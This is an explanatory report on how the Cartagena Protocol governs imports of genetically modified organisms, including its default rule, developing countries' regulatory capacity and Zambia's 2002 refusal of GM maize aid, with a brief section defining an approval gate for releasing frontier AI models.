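# Biosafety approval in developing countries and its lessons for approving advanced AI

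## How the Cartagena Protocol controls imports of modified organisms, and what a release gate for AI is

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on genetically modified organisms that cross borders. Governments adopted it in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on conserving species and ecosystems, and it took force in September 2003. Its central rule is that nobody may ship a modified seed, tree or fish into a member country for release into the environment until that country's government has assessed the risks and agreed. Developing countries pressed hardest for the rule and have worked under it for more than two decades. Their experience is relevant to whether governments should require similar consent before a company releases a very capable AI system.

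The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000) covers "living modified organisms" (LMOs), which are living things that carry a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. Living things here include viruses and sterile organisms. Modern biotechnology means laboratory work on DNA or RNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, where the result could not have come about through natural reproduction or traditional breeding. A kernel of modified maize that can still sprout is an LMO, but cooking oil pressed from it is not.

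### Who wanted the treaty and who resisted it

Modified crops reached the market in the mid-1990s. Tsioumani (2021), in *Biosafety*, a short history for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, identifies two that set off a worldwide argument: Bt cotton, which carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant toxic to certain insects, and a soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Sceptics feared that inserted genes would pass into wild relatives, that insect-killing crops would also harm useful insects, and that nobody could recall an organism once it had begun to breed in the open. There were also economic concerns, because companies had aimed the technology at a few crops that suited the farms and markets of rich countries, and a handful of firms stood to gain control over seed that smallholders depend on.

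Developing countries had another reason to want a treaty. Many had little capacity to judge a modified crop for themselves, while Canada and the United States already had national rules for biotechnology. The African group of countries made this point in its first draft of the preamble, and the final preamble still recognizes the "limited capabilities of many countries, particularly developing countries". A treaty would at least give these countries a right under international law to refuse a shipment.

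Governments were slow to agree on the protocol. The Convention of 1992 obliged its members only to consider whether they needed a biosafety protocol, a compromise between governments that wanted a firm commitment and those that did not. A working group then met six times between 1996 and 1999. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reports in *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, its 2003 record of the negotiations, that fifteen of the main articles were still entirely in dispute after the fifth meeting. In February 1999 ministers and diplomats met in Cartagena, Colombia, to adopt the text but failed to do so.

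The opposition came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, which exported modified seed and grain and negotiated together as the Miami Group. They wanted free trade in modified commodities and suspected that other governments would use environmental caution as a pretext for protecting their own farmers. Most developing countries, organised as the Like-Minded Group, opposed them, as did the European Union for much of the negotiations. Tsioumani credits the agreement partly to the chairman, the Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr, and partly to outside events, above all the collapse of the World Trade Organization's Seattle meeting amid mass protests in late 1999. Delegates adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

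Membership of the Protocol is now close to universal. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows 173 parties as of 6 July 2026, including the European Union. Of the Miami Group, however, only Uruguay has joined, with effect from 2012. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified, and Australia and the United States never signed.

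The Cartagena Protocol defines an export as a movement from one party to another. Because the United States is not a party, the duty to notify a buyer country before shipping does not bind the American government or its seed companies. Article 24 requires only that trade with non-parties be consistent with the Protocol's objective. A developing country that buys American seed can still insist on prior approval, but only through its own law.

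### One seed application, from notification to decision

Suppose a company in one member country wants to sell its Bt maize seed to farmers in another. Because farmers will plant the seed in the open, Article 7 brings the first shipment under a procedure called advance informed agreement. Most developing countries had wanted the procedure to cover every shipment, but in February 1999 negotiators limited it to the first. The procedure doesn't cover goods in transit, medicines for humans that other agreements cover, or organisms bound for "contained use" in a laboratory or similar closed facility. While the company waits for a decision, it can therefore send a few kilograms to a sealed glasshouse, if the work there meets the importing country's standards, but it cannot send seed for sale.

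Under Article 8, the exporting government must first notify the importing country's competent authority in writing, or require the exporting company to do so. Canada had proposed instead that the importer notify its own government. Annex I requires the notification to include, among other things, a description of the maize and the inserted gene, the intended use, an existing risk assessment, the crop's legal status in the exporting country (with the reasons for any ban), and a declaration that the information is correct. The exporting country must also have a law requiring this information to be accurate.

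If the authority receives the file on 4 January 2027, Article 9 gives it ninety days, until 4 April, to acknowledge receipt. Ninety days was a compromise between delegations that wanted thirty and others that wanted only "a reasonable period". The acknowledgement is largely clerical. In it, the authority tells the company when it received the file, whether the file looks complete on its face, and whether the case will follow national law or Article 10 of the Protocol. A country may choose its national law only if that law is consistent with the Protocol.

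In our case the authority picks Article 10. By the same April date, it must tell the company either that the seed may enter only after the authority consents in writing, or that the company may ship after at least ninety days even without written consent.

If the authority takes the first route, it has 270 days from receipt of the file, including the ninety days, so its deadline is 1 October 2027. By then it must approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the period by a stated amount. It must give reasons for anything other than unconditional approval. Time spent waiting for requested information doesn't count toward the 270 days. If the authority asks on 1 June for a season of field results on local insects, and the company takes 200 days to supply them, the deadline moves to 18 April 2028. Article 10 also sets no limit on the length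 of an extension, so a determined or overstretched authority can take much longer than 270 days.

If the authority never replies, its silence does not count as consent and the seed cannot be imported. Articles 9(4) and 10(5) apply this rule at both stages. It is the Protocol's default rule, a term for what the law allows while the regulator has not decided. Delegates argued about it for most of the negotiation. In 1997 the United States proposed a fixed period after which the importing country would be treated as having agreed. Most developing countries refused, and many opposed any deadline at all because they said they lacked the capacity to meet one.

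Their refusal makes sense, because under the American proposal a ministry with two biologists and a backlog would have lost its right to refuse simply by being slow. Under the adopted rule, delay instead harms the exporter and any farmer who would have gained from the seed. But the rule also lets an authority avoid giving the company the reasons an open ban would require, by never deciding. The Protocol gives a company in that position no automatic licence, and the compliance procedures foreseen in Article 34 are cooperative.

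A country can relax its import controls. Under the second route in Article 10, a company may ship after ninety days without written consent, but only if the authority has chosen that route in writing for that case. Article 13 is broader, allowing a country to declare in advance, through the Biosafety Clearing-House (the Protocol's public database of laws, decisions and risk assessments), that certain organisms may enter as soon as the exporter gives notice, or are exempt from the procedure.

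Under Article 12 the importing country may change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information about harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account. If botanists find the maize's inserted gene in a wild relative in 2030, the authority can withdraw consent, but it must tell the company and the Clearing-House within thirty days and explain why. After a refusal, the company can ask for a review if circumstances have changed or new technical evidence has appeared, and the authority must reply within ninety days. An earlier draft would also have allowed a review where a decision lacked a proper scientific basis. Negotiators dropped that ground, so a company cannot use Article 12 merely to argue that the authority reasoned badly.

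### The lighter route for grain

Most of the modified produce in world trade is grain and beans for eating, animal feed or milling, and the Miami Group had the most at stake in this trade. Exporting countries argued that grain on its way to a mill poses no serious threat to biodiversity. Many developing countries replied that grain can spill, and that farmers can plant it, since maize kernels are seeds.

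The compromise, Article 11, exempts such cargoes from advance informed agreement, so nobody has to notify each importing country before the first shipment. A member that approves a modified crop for domestic use must post the decision and a risk assessment to the Clearing-House within fifteen days if the crop may be traded as food or feed. Other countries may then restrict imports under their own rules. A developing country without such rules may declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide before the first import, based on a risk assessment and within 270 days. Cargo papers must state that the load "may contain" LMOs and that they are not intended for planting.

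A missing decision also has a different effect for grain than for seed. It keeps seed out, but under Article 11(7) a country's failure to decide on grain implies neither consent nor refusal, unless that country has specified otherwise. This was still a gain for developing countries, because a draft that Mayr circulated in December 1999 would have allowed shipments to every country that had not reacted within 270 days. The Like-Minded Group objected that this amounted to implied consent.

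In practice, Article 11 shifts work from the applicant to the importing country. With seed, the applicant submits a file to the regulator, and the seed cannot be shipped until the regulator acts. With grain, the importing country has to monitor a database, have a law in place and enforce it at the port. A state with few staff and no biosafety statute is badly placed to do any of the three, and the preamble expresses particular concern for such states.

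### Who assesses the risk, and who pays

A decision on seed has to rest on a risk assessment, a structured estimate of what harm the organism could do, how likely that harm is and how people could manage it. Under Article 15, the importing country must make sure the assessment is done. It may require the exporter to do the assessment, pay for it, or both. During the negotiations over the protocol, most countries wanted the importing country's authority to be responsible. Malaysia wanted the exporting side to do the assessment, and to help where the importing country lacked money or expertise.

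Under the method in Annex III, an assessor of the Bt maize would first list the new traits that could cause harm where farmers will grow the crop, such as a toxin that kills insects other than the pest. The assessor would then estimate how likely each harm is, given local wildlife's exposure to the crop, and how bad it would be. From these the assessor forms an overall estimate and recommends whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. Throughout, the assessor compares the crop with ordinary maize, which has ecological effects of its own. Where the level of risk remains uncertain, the authority can ask for more data, impose safeguards or monitor the crop after release. Annex III also cautions that a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily show either a particular level of risk or an absence of risk. The parties are still working on risk assessment, and the Secretariat of the Convention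 on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists risk assessment of LMOs among the decisions that governments adopted at their October 2026 meetings in Armenia.

The Cartagena Protocol allows the company that wants to sell a modified seed to produce the evidence that it is safe. This helps poor countries, which then do not have to pay for years of trials. But they still need toxicologists and ecologists to review the company's dossier critically, and preferably a laboratory that can repeat its tests. Article 22 obliges the parties to cooperate in building those skills in developing countries, though it sets no funding amounts or deadlines.

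Article 21 also makes checking harder, because a company may mark parts of its file as confidential, though it must justify the claim if the authority asks. If the authority disagrees, it must inform and consult the company and allow an internal review before disclosing the information. The company's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and emergency plans can never be confidential. Outside scientists can therefore see the summary, but the data they would need to redo the analysis may be confidential.

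### Refusing without proof of harm

The best-known part of the Protocol is its precaution clause, which appears in Article 10(6) for seed and almost word for word in Article 11(8) for grain. Even if scientists do not know enough to be certain how much harm an organism might do, a country may take a decision to avoid or minimise that harm, including refusing the import. Tsioumani describes the two provisions as among the most explicit uses of precaution in any multilateral environmental agreement.

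Article 10(6) goes further than the declaration it grew out of. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration applies where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. Neither limit appears in Article 10(6). The Miami Group noticed the difference and tried to have the clause removed in the last week of talks, calling it superfluous. The clause survived in softer form. An earlier draft referred to a country's freedom to prohibit an import under uncertainty, while the final version refers to "taking a decision, as appropriate", which also allows a country to approve the import with conditions.

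The clause protects a country that refuses an import less clearly than it seems to, because the same countries have also signed trade agreements. The preamble states that the Protocol does not change existing rights and obligations, but also that it is not subordinate to other agreements. Negotiators who disagreed could each point to a statement that supported their position, and later trade disputes had to deal with the ambiguity.

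Article 26 also lets a country weigh social and economic effects, but more narrowly than many developing countries wanted. They had sought to include these effects in the risk assessment. The final text makes them a separate, optional consideration, limits them to effects that arise from the organism's impact on biodiversity, and requires the country to respect its other international obligations. A government could cite the loss of traditional maize varieties that a village has kept for generations, but it would be hard to use the article simply to protect local seed merchants from competition.

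### What a release gate for AI would be

A release gate is a legal rule that a product may not be released until a named body has approved it. The Protocol's procedure for seed is one example. A release gate for AI would forbid developers to release certain systems, presumably the most capable general-purpose models of the day (often called frontier models), until a public authority had approved them.

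Much of what people call AI regulation involves no such permission. A law may require a company to publish its safety policy, report serious incidents to a regulator, or test a model for dangerous abilities before launch. A company that has done all this still needs nobody's consent to release the model, even if the test results are alarming. Testing is the duty most easily mistaken for approval, but it is part of a gate only when someone outside the company can review the results and forbid the release.

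A gate with the Protocol's default rule differs from a duty to publish or report in what happens if the regulator does nothing: the model stays unreleased under the gate, but goes out on schedule under the duty. A rule that makes a developer give notice and wait ninety days, during which the authority can block the launch, is also a gate, but a regulator that misses the deadline has in effect approved the model. The United States proposed this default for seed in 1997. A law that sets up a gate also has to define which event counts as release. For seed it is the first shipment across a border, but for an AI model it could be the opening of a public service, the publication of the trained parameters for anyone to download, or the first use by the company's own staff.

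## How often the procedure has been used, and with what staff

Article 35 of the Protocol requires the parties to evaluate, at least every five years, how well the Protocol works. These reviews are the main record of how often countries have used advance informed agreement. In a later decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and review (Article 35)*, the parties conceded that the first review, due in 2008, could not be meaningful because they had no method for it and too little experience of running the Protocol. The third review drew on 105 national reports, from 62 per cent of parties by the Convention on Biological Diversity's count. The fourth, from August 2020, has the fullest figures on use.

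The data come from national reports, in which each government answers a questionnaire about itself. In its *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity compared the reports it had received by 15 January 2020 with a baseline, mainly reports filed by the end of 2011 and a 2013 survey. Of 171 parties, 99 had filed a complete report in time. Most comparisons include only countries that had also answered at the baseline, at most 94 for some questions and 71 for others.

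The figures are governments' assessments of their own capacity, and they omit any ministry too short of staff to fill in a long questionnaire. Two committees that reviewed the figures noted, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* (2020), that they were based on a limited number of reports and might need updating. Capacity across all members was probably worse than the figures suggest.

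### Fifteen countries with a decision

During the reporting period, roughly the four years to 2019, 19 parties (21 per cent of those that answered) received a notification that someone wanted to import a modified organism for release into the environment. Fifteen parties took a decision in response to a notification. Seven approved the import with conditions, two approved it without conditions and two prohibited it. The analysis gives no outcome for the other four.

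These are counts of countries, so a country that handled one application weighs the same as one that handled thirty. They also include notifications under a country's own law, so an American seed company's application to a ministry in Asia would be included even though the United States is not a party.

Both shares had fallen since the baseline, by 13 percentage points for notifications and 14 for decisions. Part of the fall may come from a change in the questionnaire, because the older version covered notifications from any period and the newer one covered only those from the latest reporting period.

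### Staff, laboratories and budgets

Fifty-one of the parties (55 per cent) reported that they had fully introduced the legal and administrative measures the Protocol requires, and another 39 per cent had introduced some. The secretariat's figures for this and four other measures of capacity differ widely by region.

| Share of reporting parties with: | All | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific | Central and Eastern Europe | Western Europe and others |
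|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures fully in place | 55% | 30% | 8% | 63% | 81% | 100% |
| Guidance on risk assessment in use | 72% | 58% | 31% | 89% | 86% | 100% |
| Reliable access to a laboratory that can detect LMOs | 87% | 79% | 69% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Capacity to respond to an unintended cross-border release | 70% | 53% | 38% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| No unmet needs for training or institutions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13% | 83% |

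The percentages for Latin America and the Caribbean differ by multiples of about eight points, which implies a sample of 13 countries, so the 8 per cent with full measures would be one country.

Permanent biosafety staff were in place in 94 per cent of parties, with the biggest increase since the baseline in Africa, but only 47 per cent of parties thought they had enough staff. In 31 per cent of countries, between one and nine people had ever trained in risk assessment, and in 7 per cent nobody had. So few people would have to cover molecular biology, toxicology and ecology for every application, often alongside other work. Import controls also depend on customs officers, and 41 per cent of parties had not trained any to deal with LMOs.

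Fifty-eight per cent had a mechanism for giving biosafety a budget, and another 23 per cent had one to some extent. Only 35 per cent had predictable and reliable funding for building their capacity.

Sixty-five per cent of parties reported adequate institutional capacity, although fewer than half had enough staff and no African or Latin American party reported that its needs had been met. The most likely explanation is that the question about capacity covered only the administrative functions the Protocol requires, such as receiving a file and replying on time. An office can perform these functions without being able to find a mistake in a company's toxicology.

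### Paying for laws on paper

Much of the legal work in poorer countries began with money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), the Convention's financial mechanism. The GEF paid governments, through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), to draft national biosafety frameworks. A framework sets out a country's biosafety policy, a draft law, a procedure for handling applications and a way of consulting the public.

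The Global Environment Facility's *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005) drew on visits to 11 countries, a review of 38 completed frameworks and interviews with people involved. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office concludes in its summary that the programme helped countries ratify the protocol quickly and supported frameworks in more than 130 of them. It also concludes that the projects had too little money, that the complexity of each country's situation was underestimated, and that interested groups were involved unevenly.

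A biosafety framework is a plan that a parliament must turn into enforceable law, and two decades later many countries still haven't done this. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *T17 (Biosafety)*, a guide to using GEF money, shows that the fund's eighth financing cycle was still meant to give countries working frameworks. Several governments complained in their 2019 reports that GEF grants were hard to get and projects took a long time to prepare. Only 31 parties had raised money for biosafety beyond their regular budgets, 13 fewer than at the baseline, and about a third of them received less than 50,000 dollars.

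### What the Compliance Committee can do about it

A committee with members from each region runs the Cartagena Protocol's compliance procedures. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) covers the committee's June 2026 meeting in Montreal. By then 18 parties, including Botswana, Lebanon, Liberia, Morocco and Tunisia, had submitted action plans for passing the biosafety laws they lacked. Yemen, for example, planned to have a law by the end of 2027, but its government had since reported that national circumstances were delaying it.

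Eight more parties had not produced the plan the Committee had requested. Two of these, the Gambia and Somalia, reported that they now had partial measures. The other six (Djibouti, Kuwait and the island states of the Bahamas, Cabo Verde, Dominica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) had not answered the Committee's repeated requests. The Committee decided that it could do no more by letter and would invite them to online meetings instead.

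The strongest measure the report describes is a formal caution, which the parties had issued to Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for failing to file national reports. Belize and Libya then filed with the help of GEF funding, but Papua New Guinea has filed no third, fourth or fifth report. The Committee had more success getting countries to report than getting them to pass biosafety laws, and it acknowledged only limited progress on the laws. It observed that the technical staff who draft a law do not control whether it passes.

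Thirteen parties, including Algeria and Saudi Arabia, had not told the Clearing-House which national authority was competent to handle applications, so an exporter trying to follow the Protocol would have no listed office to write to. Seven parties, including Chad, Gabon and Paraguay, had reported partial measures but had published either none of them or only the framework that the GEF paid for.

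### What the Clearing-House contains

In January 2012 the Clearing-House held 650 approvals and other decisions on importing or using LMOs, and 79 per cent of them had a matching summary of a risk assessment. By January 2020, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's analysis, it held 2,134 decisions, and 96 per cent had a summary. By then developing countries and former communist economies had filed 4,438 records of all kinds, up from 1,445, and accounted for two thirds of the total.

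The 96 per cent figure measures only whether a summary exists. The secretariat had no data on whether the summaries describe sound, case-by-case assessments, which matters to a small ministry that hopes to rely on another country's work. The database is also less reliable for warning countries than as a register. The Compliance Committee found that it lacked numerous illegal or unintentional shipments that governments had disclosed in their 2026 reports, so a neighbouring country that consulted only the Clearing-House would not have learned of them.

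### The review of 2026

By June 2026, 135 parties, or 78 per cent, had filed their fifth national reports. Only 119 had met the February deadline, and the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) had announced that it would leave late reports out of the fifth review. The on-time reports still give the review a broader base than in 2020, but it does not directly update the 2020 figures on use, 19 and 15. None of the indicators listed in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* counts notifications or import decisions.

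The new review covers resources more directly. In the fifth report, a version of which is in the Biosafety Clearing-House, governments state whether their national budget has money for biosafety and whether it is adequate. Delegates discussed the results in Nairobi in August 2026, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) records two percentages they cited. Vanuatu, speaking for the Pacific island states, said that almost three quarters of parties had insufficient national resources for biosafety or none. Peru said that 80 per cent of parties still lacked the capacity to identify LMOs.

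These results look much worse than those from 2020, when 81 per cent of parties had at least some mechanism for a biosafety budget and 77 per cent reported that they could identify LMOs that might cause harm. The two budget figures can both be true, because a country can have a budget line with very little money in it, and Vanuatu's figure concerns the amount. Peru's figure is harder to reconcile with the 2020 one, though it may count every country that wants more help with identification, including those that can already do some of it. Neither 2020 percentage is a good guide to whether a regulator can check a company's claims.

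The Nairobi meeting agreed on a draft decision that notes "with concern" that important gaps persist, especially in risk assessment and in detecting and identifying LMOs. It cites a shortage of accredited laboratories and of certified reference materials, the standard samples laboratories need to identify a particular modified crop, especially one new to the market. It also encourages countries to set up regional networks of risk assessors to review one another's work, and recognises that rapid change in biotechnology is making the work harder.

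Governments could not agree on how to pay for this. Malawi wanted a paragraph calling for direct, predictable and dedicated funding for biosafety through the GEF. Japan objected to "direct", Norway and the European Union wanted more discussion, and the European Union asked to keep the entire paragraph in square brackets, which mark unsettled text. Pledges for the GEF's ninth cycle, which covers all its environmental work, came to about 3.9 billion dollars, which African governments said was close to 27 per cent less than for the eighth.

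The draft went to the parties' meeting in Yerevan, which the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity scheduled for 19 to 30 October 2026. Governments adopted the decision on risk assessment of living modified organisms (LMOs) there, along with other decisions.

### Why so few countries received an application

The count may be low because the procedure itself discourages applications. A company has to assemble a file for each country, the authority can extend its deadline without limit, and the seed cannot be imported if the authority never replies. Many firms would not apply where the market is small and the ministry has two biologists. Nearly a quarter of parties did not legally require exporters to notify them, which leaves a company unsure what it would be applying for.

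The other explanation is that there was little to apply for. Companies have modified only a few crops for sale, and most of the trade in them is grain, which falls under the simpler procedure. The full procedure also covers only the first shipment of a given seed, so a country that approved a variety of Bt cotton in 2005 could import it every year afterwards without adding to the count. Crops that a country's own scientists develop aren't counted either, because they don't cross a border.

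The 2020 figures give this second account more support. Sixty parties had made some kind of decision on modified organisms in the period, four times as many as had decided on an import for release. Forty-three had carried out risk assessments, and a quarter of those parties had done a hundred or more. Regulators in these countries were busy, but most of their work was not on new seed from abroad. However, the analysis does not break the sixty down by region, and some of the busiest were probably European.

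The regional pattern also counts against the idea that weak regulators caused the decline. The share of countries receiving notifications fell by 44 percentage points in the Western European group and by 19 in Central and Eastern Europe, where laws and laboratories were strongest. It did not change in Africa or in Asia and the Pacific. Long political resistance to modified crops in Europe may still have persuaded companies that applying there would be futile. The change in the questionnaire could also account for some of the drop.

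The reviews cannot show how strict approval is in the poorest countries. Only two of the eleven known decisions were prohibitions, but the figures would leave out any company that did not apply because it expected years of delay. Governments fill in the questionnaires, and they cannot report applications that nobody made. A better test would follow one crop that several countries had reason to want and record what each country's regulator did with it.

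## Zambia's refusal of modified food aid in 2002

In 2002, after bad weather ruined harvests across most of southern Africa, the United States offered six countries in the region maize as famine relief, part of which was genetically modified. Five governments accepted it, most after asking for it to be milled first. Zambia refused it, although nearly three million of its people were short of food.

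### From acceptance to refusal

Zambia's cereal harvest that year was 738,000 tonnes, a third below the average of the previous five years. The figure comes from *Foreign Assistance* (2003), an audit of the relief effort by GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency. Many farmers had received seed and fertiliser late, and the rains then stopped while the crop was still growing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food Crisis in Southern Africa* noted that the country also had no grain reserve.

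In February and March 2002, officials from the United States and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, told the Zambian government that donated maize would probably include modified varieties. American grain handlers mix modified and ordinary maize, so almost any shipment could contain modified grain. Zambia had accepted American maize for years, and in June its vice-president said the country would gladly take maize that Zimbabwe had turned down. Zambia had no biosafety framework to apply to the grain, according to CorpWatch's *Zambia*.

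Public opposition grew in June and July, with strong backing from the main opposition party. On 12 August ministers held an open meeting in Lusaka, the capital. Killeen (2002), a sympathetic eyewitness, recalled in *The other side of the story from Zambia* that almost everyone spoke against modified food except the WFP, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a South African biosafety expert and two University of Zambia deans. The US State Department later complained that the audience had shouted down scientists on the other side. On 16 August the government suspended imports and distribution.

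USAID then invited seven Zambian scientists to examine the evidence. In September they visited laboratories and regulators in the United States, and afterwards in South Africa and several European countries. They ran no experiments on the grain. They reported that distributing it carried a high risk of eroding local maize varieties, that the evidence on its safety as food was inconclusive, and that planting it could endanger exports to Europe. On 29 October the government made its refusal final.

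Eight or nine months passed between the first warning and the final refusal, about as long as the 270 days the Cartagena Protocol allows for a decision on seed. The scientific review took about ten weeks. USAID told GAO that developing countries had almost always needed a year or more for such reviews, which is too slow for famine relief.

### A refusal without the Protocol

The Protocol had no legal role in the decision, because it was not yet in force and Zambia ratified it only in 2004. The agriculture minister, Mundia Sikatana, still used its language. According to SADOCC's *Zambia* (2002), he justified the refusal by citing "the current scientific uncertainty" and the precautionary principle.

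Even if the Cartagena Protocol had been in force, its advance consent procedure would not have covered the maize, which was meant for eating. In mid-2002 the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) mistakenly said that the procedure applied to food aid, and he advised governments to have the grain milled. He issued a correction after the United States objected, but FAO's representatives in Malawi and Zimbabwe later gave similar advice.

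Zambia refused the maize by government decision, as a state may refuse any cargo. The WFP's policy gave it some support, since donated food had to meet the safety standards of both the donor and the recipient. But if a country had no standard for modified food, the WFP had nothing to check the food against. *Feeding the famine?* (Zerbe, 2004), a critical study of American aid policy, reports that the WFP had distributed modified food in Latin America, South Asia and Africa without the recipient governments' approval. By early September 2002, some 19,000 tonnes of the disputed maize were already stored in Zambia.

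### What anyone could have tested

Zambians eat maize meal at nearly every meal, while Americans eat fairly little maize. Critics of the aid argued that American experience was therefore weak evidence about people who would eat much more of the grain, and that nobody had studied its effects on people weakened by hunger. The point about dose was reasonable, but it identified no particular harm. The mission's report went further, warning that modified organisms can "compromise immunity in people with poor health status", as quoted by Innocent Sithole in an article for the news service SciDev.Net. European Union scientists had found no evidence of harm from the modified maize varieties they had assessed.

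GAO asked seven biotechnology experts to review how well the mission's report reflected the science. Two called it fair and accurate on health, two disagreed and three gave no answer. Three called it fair and accurate on the environment, two disagreed, one was unsure and one did not respond.

Zambia could not settle the health question itself. *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food* (Times Higher Education, 2002) reported that Zambian scientists said they lacked the expertise to judge the food and the means to monitor it. A laboratory in South Africa or Europe could have partly addressed the critics' concern within months by feeding animals a maize-heavy, protein-poor diet with and without the modified grain, but no test could have ruled out effects over decades in time to help.

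Each party relied on someone else's judgement of the food's safety. On 23 August, FAO, the World Health Organization and the WFP declared the food unlikely to endanger health, based on national assessments, mainly the American one. The European Commission's delegation suggested that governments use existing evaluations rather than wait to repeat them. Zambia relied on more cautious foreign opinion. *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK* (Coghlan, 2003) cites a Zambian scientist who said that doubts voiced by the British Medical Association were the main reason for the refusal.

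GAO's experts generally agreed that modified maize would cross with local maize if farmers planted it, but they disagreed about whether this justified a ban. The State Department argued that genes already flow between traditional varieties and modern hybrids, and that American hybrids would probably grow badly in southern Africa. Andrew Natsios, the head of USAID, said that starving people eat seeds rather than plant them. Zerbe replies that farmers in Mexico had planted modified grain they received as aid. Zambian agronomists could have tested how well the American maize grew in an isolated plot, but the test would have taken a full season, and the emergency would have been over by then.

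The export risk was the easiest to check, because it depended on what European buyers would do. On 28 August the European Commission's delegation in Lusaka said that growing modified maize had no effect on a country's ability to export other farm products to the EU. This answered the legal question, but private buyers could still set stricter terms, and the political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that they did. In his account, as retold in a University of Pittsburgh lecture, British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a Lusaka vegetable company, to warn that modified food aid would put its organic baby corn exports at risk. Agriflora and other exporters then took their case to President Levy Mwanawasa. If this account is right, accepting the grain threatened Zambian exports whether or not it was harmful.

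### Milled grain in the neighbouring countries

Maize meal cannot sprout as whole kernels can, and Zimbabwe distinguished between the two before the crisis peaked. In December 2001 it refused 14,300 tonnes of American maize that nobody could certify as unmodified, but a month later it accepted 8,500 tonnes of American corn meal. In 2002 Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique agreed to take the disputed maize after South Africa, which grew modified crops itself, offered to mill it. Lesotho also asked for milling but, by Zerbe's account, soon dropped the request. Swaziland set no conditions.

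A ministry that admits modified maize only as meal does not have to estimate how far pollen will travel or how a new gene will behave in local maize, because meal cannot grow. This condition suits a state with few scientists, since it requires only access to a mill and some control over the grain until it is milled.

Milling does not, however, address doubts about whether the maize is safe to eat. Governments that took the milled maize accepted the American and UN view that it was safe as food, and Zerbe infers that they cared more about the environment and trade than about health. According to Broadbent (2012), *Research-based evidence in African policy debates*, Zambia refused even milled maize for its own citizens but eventually allowed it for some 130,000 Angolan refugees in camps. That exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that the food might be toxic.

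The milling condition also made aid more expensive and slower to deliver. The WFP estimated that milling in South Africa could add up to 80 dollars a tonne, and locally milled meal kept for three months, compared with twelve for whole maize. The United States refused to mill the grain at home because this would have doubled the cost of its aid and might have suggested that whole maize was unsafe. At one point more than 80,000 tonnes bound for Zimbabwe sat in ports waiting for permits. Malawi preferred meal but did not let the rule slow deliveries. It milled only small quantities, so some whole grain probably reached villages, where farmers could have planted it.

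### The effect on hunger

GAO counted 76,000 tonnes of refused maize (other accounts give 35,000), of which 19,000 were already in the country and 57,000 were on offer. It calculated that the 76,000 tonnes would have fed 1.5 million Zambians for three months. On paper, this was considerably more than enough to cover Zambia's shortfall in food aid cereals for July to December 2002. ENN's *Uganda learns from Zambian GM food controversy* records that local people broke into the stores and took some of the maize before the WFP moved the rest to Malawi.

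In a survey covering August to December, 78 per cent of Zambian households reported eating fewer meals, and 58 per cent had gone a whole day without food. The refusal does not explain all of this hunger. In those months the WFP delivered less than 40 per cent of the cereals it had planned for each of Zambia, Lesotho, Mozambique and Zimbabwe, and the last three had not refused the maize outright. Donors' pledges were too small and came too late. Malawi and Swaziland received 87 and 76 per cent of their planned cereals, which USAID officials attributed partly to their looser rules on modified grain.

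Other food replaced some of the refused maize. The United States sent sorghum and bulgur wheat, though stocks were limited, and European donors gave more. By March 2003, aid and commercial imports together had considerably exceeded Zambia's estimated cereal gap, although rural markets had still been badly short of food in January. Surveys of young children in selected districts of Zambia and three neighbours mostly found acute malnutrition rates of 2 to 8 per cent, below the 10 to 15 per cent that marks a severe food crisis. The surveys left out adults and towns, and could have missed local pockets of starvation.

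This evidence does not support claims that the refusal killed large numbers of people. GAO concluded that relief had averted famine in the region and gave no count of deaths caused by Zambia's decision. The hunger deaths it reported, at least 500 to 1,000 by one charity's estimate, occurred in Malawi between January and April 2002, before Zambia's refusal. USAID told GAO in 2003 that the impact on food deliveries "was not catastrophic", because only one country had held out and the WFP could send the grain elsewhere. The refusal probably prolonged and deepened hunger for people who could not afford market prices, but nobody has measured by how much.

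### Consent under pressure

In July 2002 the State Department told its embassies to press for unrestricted entry of food aid and warned that delay endangered millions of lives. Tony Hall, the US ambassador to the WFP, called Zambia's decision a crime against humanity. Mwanawasa replied that hunger did not entitle anyone to use his people as guinea pigs. James Morris, the WFP's director, said everyone was entitled to decide, but that relief for 14.4 million people would have been severely hindered if every country had taken Zambia's position (Mantell, 2002).

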